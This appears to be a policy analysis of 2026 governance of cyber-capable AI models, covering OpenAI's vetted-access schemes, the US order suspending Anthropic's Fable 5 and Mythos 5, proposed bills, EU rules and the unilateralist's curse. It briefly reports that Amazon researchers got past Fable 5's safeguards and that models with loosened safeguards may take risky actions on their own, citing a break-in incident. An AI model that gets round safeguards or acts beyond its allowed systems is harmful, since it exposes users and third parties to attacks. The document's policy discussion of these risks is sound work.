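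A model can cause harm even if its user is honest, so vetting users can't replace precautions against the model's own actions. In August OpenAI acknowledged that running models with reduced safeguards carries risks from misalignment as well as misuse. It urged customers to isolate such models and have a second check review risky actions before the model takes them. Eric Wallace, a researcher at OpenAI, told Johnson that customers worried that something like the Hugging Face break-in could happen while they tested their own systems. OpenAI therefore included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training to teach the model which systems to leave alone.

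OpenAI's vetting has already failed at least once. In August it disclosed that it had fixed a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. Those members had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of readmission, which suggests that OpenAI had admitted some people without a proper check. In its notice, OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused one. Because the fault affected Blue rather than Red, an attacker would probably have gained little help with advanced attacks.

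The more members a scheme has, the more likely it is that at least one will misuse it. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious misuse in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 2,000 it is about 86%. A developer that admits thousands of organisations should therefore assume that some access will leak, and make sure that it can detect leaks and cut off access. The ability to cut off access is an advantage over the need-to-know scheme for the bird flu papers, because recipients would still have known what they had read. But the developer can't recover exploits that a member has already built.

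### Numbers, refusals and waiting times

*OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI's scheme had thousands of defenders in early September, across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The number of organisations may be smaller, because one organisation can have several workspaces. Later that month, in an announcement about its work for the US government, OpenAI promised every verified government body Blue access at half the normal price. These bodies can also request Red access at full price.

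Outsiders can't tell from the membership figure whether the scheme is fair. They would also need to know how many people applied, how many OpenAI rejected, how the results differed by country and type of applicant, and how long applicants waited. OpenAI gives no typical waiting time. It says only that verification may be quick, but that the final timing depends on a wider review. A month's delay would matter a good deal to a maintainer who has to patch a reported flaw before a disclosure deadline.

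The evidence on how often the models refuse is better. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models. OpenAI's own test supports this. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available only to vetted users, completed little more than half of the advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of the security company SpecterOps, said the newer model had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier ones had not solved after weeks of occasional effort. His example is promising, but it doesn't show what most members experience, because SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner and OpenAI chose to publish the comment.

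### The dispute over members' data

On 30 October OpenAI emailed Daybreak Blue members to say that from 29 November it would start using Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including their safeguards against cyber misuse. It would do so even if the member had switched off the setting that allows training. Business and enterprise customers were exempt (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*).

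Until that email, OpenAI had not trained on these sessions. To join, members had to turn on its advanced account security, which automatically switched off training.

Members objected because their sessions can contain unpatched flaws, often in the software of clients who were promised confidentiality. A model trained on such a session might later reveal the flaw to someone else. Johnson reported that members also feared OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with their businesses.

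OpenAI backed down within hours and promised a separate way to opt out, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026). Cornelißen wrote on 1 November that OpenAI had not yet explained how this would work and had promised details shortly before the 29th. OpenAI could still use sessions for safety purposes if they were flagged in a safety review.

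Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that the company had meant to use the data only to prevent abuse, not to train on defenders' work. That is hard to reconcile with the email, in which OpenAI said it would use the sessions "to improve our models" and mentioned safeguards as one part of this. The email may have been badly drafted, but members could hardly have read it the way Matin described.

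OpenAI needs records of what members do to catch an insider or a stolen account, and examples of real misuse would help it build better classifiers. But it can investigate suspicious sessions without training general models on everyone's research. It would keep most of the safety benefit if it trained those models only on research from members who agree.

The exemption for businesses made the proposal harder to defend. Independent researchers can't apply for Red and mostly use personal accounts, so the members with the least access would also have had the weakest data protection. If they respond by withholding their most serious findings from the model, the scheme will be least helpful in fixing those flaws.

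## Who has the authority to decide

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their trusted access schemes, and until June 2026 they also decided for themselves when to release a model. That month, the US government forced two Anthropic models offline and approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model.

A release decision needs someone to judge the evidence about what the model can do, someone with the power to stop the release, and someone to answer for a harmful release or a needless block. These roles can belong to different bodies. In 2012 the NSABB judged the bird flu papers but could not stop their publication, while the Dutch government could block one by refusing an export licence.

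### The executive order and the export order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must develop classified tests of cyber capability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other security officials, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

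Under the order, developers may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The administration had earlier considered 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* predicted that participation might become nearly mandatory in practice, because companies that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny. Agencies had until 1 August to design the review, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

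Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

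On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

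In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that Amazon's technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

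Security experts who had seen the evidence mostly agreed with Anthropic about the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the model the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

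A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated instead of fixing it or pausing access. An official said that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the standard set by Mythos. This is the best case for the order, because even if the flaws in Amazon's report were trivial, the report showed that someone could get past the safeguards on an unusually dangerous model. But it did not show that anyone could reach the dangerous abilities, and officials could have asked for a repair with a short deadline before forcing a recall.

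### GPT-5.6 Sol and the end of the order

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers. The government approved each customer individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI said that Sol did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold, but that combining it with other tools could create unforeseen risks.

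The arrangement went further than the executive order (Quartz, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The government cleared the model for wider release in July.

Also on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days. This order makes sense if officials trusted Mythos 5's vetted users more than Fable 5's safeguards.

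The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. But the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended.

Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
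- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

Anthropic presented these as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell which, if any, the government demanded. The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One criterion is how much a jailbreak lets the user do that existing tools don't. Amazon's finding would have scored very low on that criterion, because all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the one exploit demonstration in the report.

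### What the government did not explain

The government did not publish its order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The article's best guess is that Commerce used the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, under which it can privately tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly used such letters for semiconductor exports to China. It is not obvious how a tool for finding software flaws would contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

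An export order was also a strange remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. The order stopped both only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. Like the Dutch officials in 2012, the US government seems to have used export law because it had no law made for the purpose.

Officials also did not publicly explain why one narrow bypass justified a recall, or what another company would have to do to avoid one. Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. On 1 July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald. His statement gave the impression of an approval system, which the government had expressly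 declined to create in the June executive order.

This secrecy could discourage companies from reporting dangers. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed the tighter scrutiny partly on Amodei. Sacks said Amodei had told Washington in April that he had created a cyber weapon. A developer who saw that scrutiny might say less about its own model.

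### Federal review at the end of 2026

Federal review is still formally voluntary, but the government expects to approve the most capable models before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring such approval would largely formalise what the administration already does. An official had told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

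In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). It has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor can judge the evidence, but stopping a release still depends on the company's decision or on whatever pressure the government can apply.

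Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals to replace this arrangement, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Main approach | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
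| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Turn current practice into a licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Federal safety requirements, with emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harm to third parties |
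| Revised FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a blocking power, but no binding federal safety standards | Leave developers the most freedom in how they manage risk |

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. By then the models under review would probably be far more capable than Mythos 5.

Other proposals from 2026 include a power to stop models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, House members introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined a blocking power with a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and would have overridden state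 AI laws.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not require official approval before a model is released, but it places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists offensive cyber capability among the risks that signatories must assess.

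The developer therefore judges the evidence first, but the Commission can run its own evaluation. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these rules, including by requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the US order of 12 June, a recall under the Act would be based on duties that the developer could read in advance.

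### Companies, governments or independent assessors

The case for letting companies decide is that they know their models best. Amodei, who favours regulation, acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs. In 2023 and 2024 he thought early laws might create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic supported only transparency rules. Companies can also act quickly, as Anthropic did in April when it withheld Mythos Preview without waiting for permission.

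In June, OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that government approval of customers should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. This objection was narrower than a defence of company control. OpenAI had called for licensing of powerful models a few years earlier, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and it said in a statement reported by Fortune (2026) that it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. A company can consistently accept government tests of its model and still object to officials choosing its customers.

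Supporters of government decisions say that companies have too much to gain from a release to judge it fairly. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent testing before companies use a model internally. A review at release would miss that internal use. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, supports their case for earlier testing.

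Amodei compares AI models to aeroplanes, which need testing and certification before they can carry passengers. He wants mandatory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could then block a model that poses unacceptable risk in those areas, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

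Anthropic's lobbying may not match that position. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Though this is one critic's reading of a draft, it is a good reason to judge the company by the bills it supports as well as by its chief executive's essays.

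The June events are evidence both for and against giving governments this power. The government could stop a model within hours, which no outside auditor could have done. But it was secretive and may have treated one company differently from others. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan's complaint about the choice of OpenAI's customers: "No law. No process. No oversight." A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would fix much of this.

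A law requiring review would not by itself give the government enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a mandatory review is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every major release. If the agency falls behind, it has to either approve models it has barely tested or delay models that may be harmless.

Independent assessors could supply some of that capacity. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues that detailed rules go out of date too quickly. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for what happens after they approve a model. Schiff wants independent monitors inside the companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

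A developer that can choose its assessor has a reason to choose a lenient one. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning assessors to companies, but it would still need its own experts to supervise them. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that, with only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

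Lawmakers have paid less attention to who should be held responsible for a mistake. After the controversy over California's SB 1047, state lawmakers moved away from liability and towards requiring companies to publish their safety plans, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company can comply with such a law and still release a model that causes great harm. Civil penalties and liability, as in the SAFE AI Act, would give it a stronger reason to be careful. A government should also have to answer for blocking a harmless model, at least by giving reasons that a court can review. Anthropic and its customers bore the losses from the order in June.

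### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to each company has another drawback, even if every company is careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so everyone finds out.

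The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take an action alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. The action goes ahead as soon as one person's estimate is favourable, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone. That person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

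Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do one unit more harm than good, and that each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer then wrongly judges the release beneficial about 16% of the time. If *n* developers judge independently, the chance that at least one releases the model is 1 − 0.84ⁿ.

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one does |
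|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that the developers share their evidence before anyone acts, defer to a joint decision, or each demand a larger expected benefit because others could also act. With five developers in the example, each would have to estimate a net benefit of about 0.8 units, instead of anything above zero, to bring the risk back to 16%. This extra caution would rarely stop a good release. If the true net benefit were one unit, at least one of the five would go ahead more than 98% of the time.

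Leading laboratories fit this model only partly. They have different AI systems to release, with different safeguards. Their errors are probably correlated, because they use many of the same tests. If so, the figures in the table are too high, but the laboratories could also all be wrong together. A hosted release is also partly reversible, as the events of June showed. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits than Mythos Preview, so the two companies may have judged different risks correctly, although this looks like a case of the more optimistic company going first.

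The curse comes from honest mistakes, but competition between laboratories can also lead a company to release a model it considers dangerous because it expects a rival to do so anyway. One release can also influence the next. OpenAI's policy, for example, lets it lower its safeguards in some cases if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable ones.

The model fits open-weight developers much better, because a single release gives everyone the capability permanently. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it in effect overrode Anthropic's decision to keep such exploit-building ability from the general public. As more developers reach a given level of capability, the chance that one of them will publish the weights rises, even if each is as careful as before.

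A national regulator can protect against this only among the developers under its authority. Congress could require approval for every American model, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its model's weights. An international agreement would reach further, but it would have to include nearly every country with a capable developer, because a single developer outside it could still release a dangerous model.

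Giving several authorities a veto creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also discuss. If a federal agency, a state and the European Commission could each stop a worldwide release, the most pessimistic of them would decide and would block too many good releases. Wrongly blocking a hosted model is usually easier to correct than releasing harmful open weights, because the developer can restore access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but nobody can recall published weights such as those of GLM-5.3.
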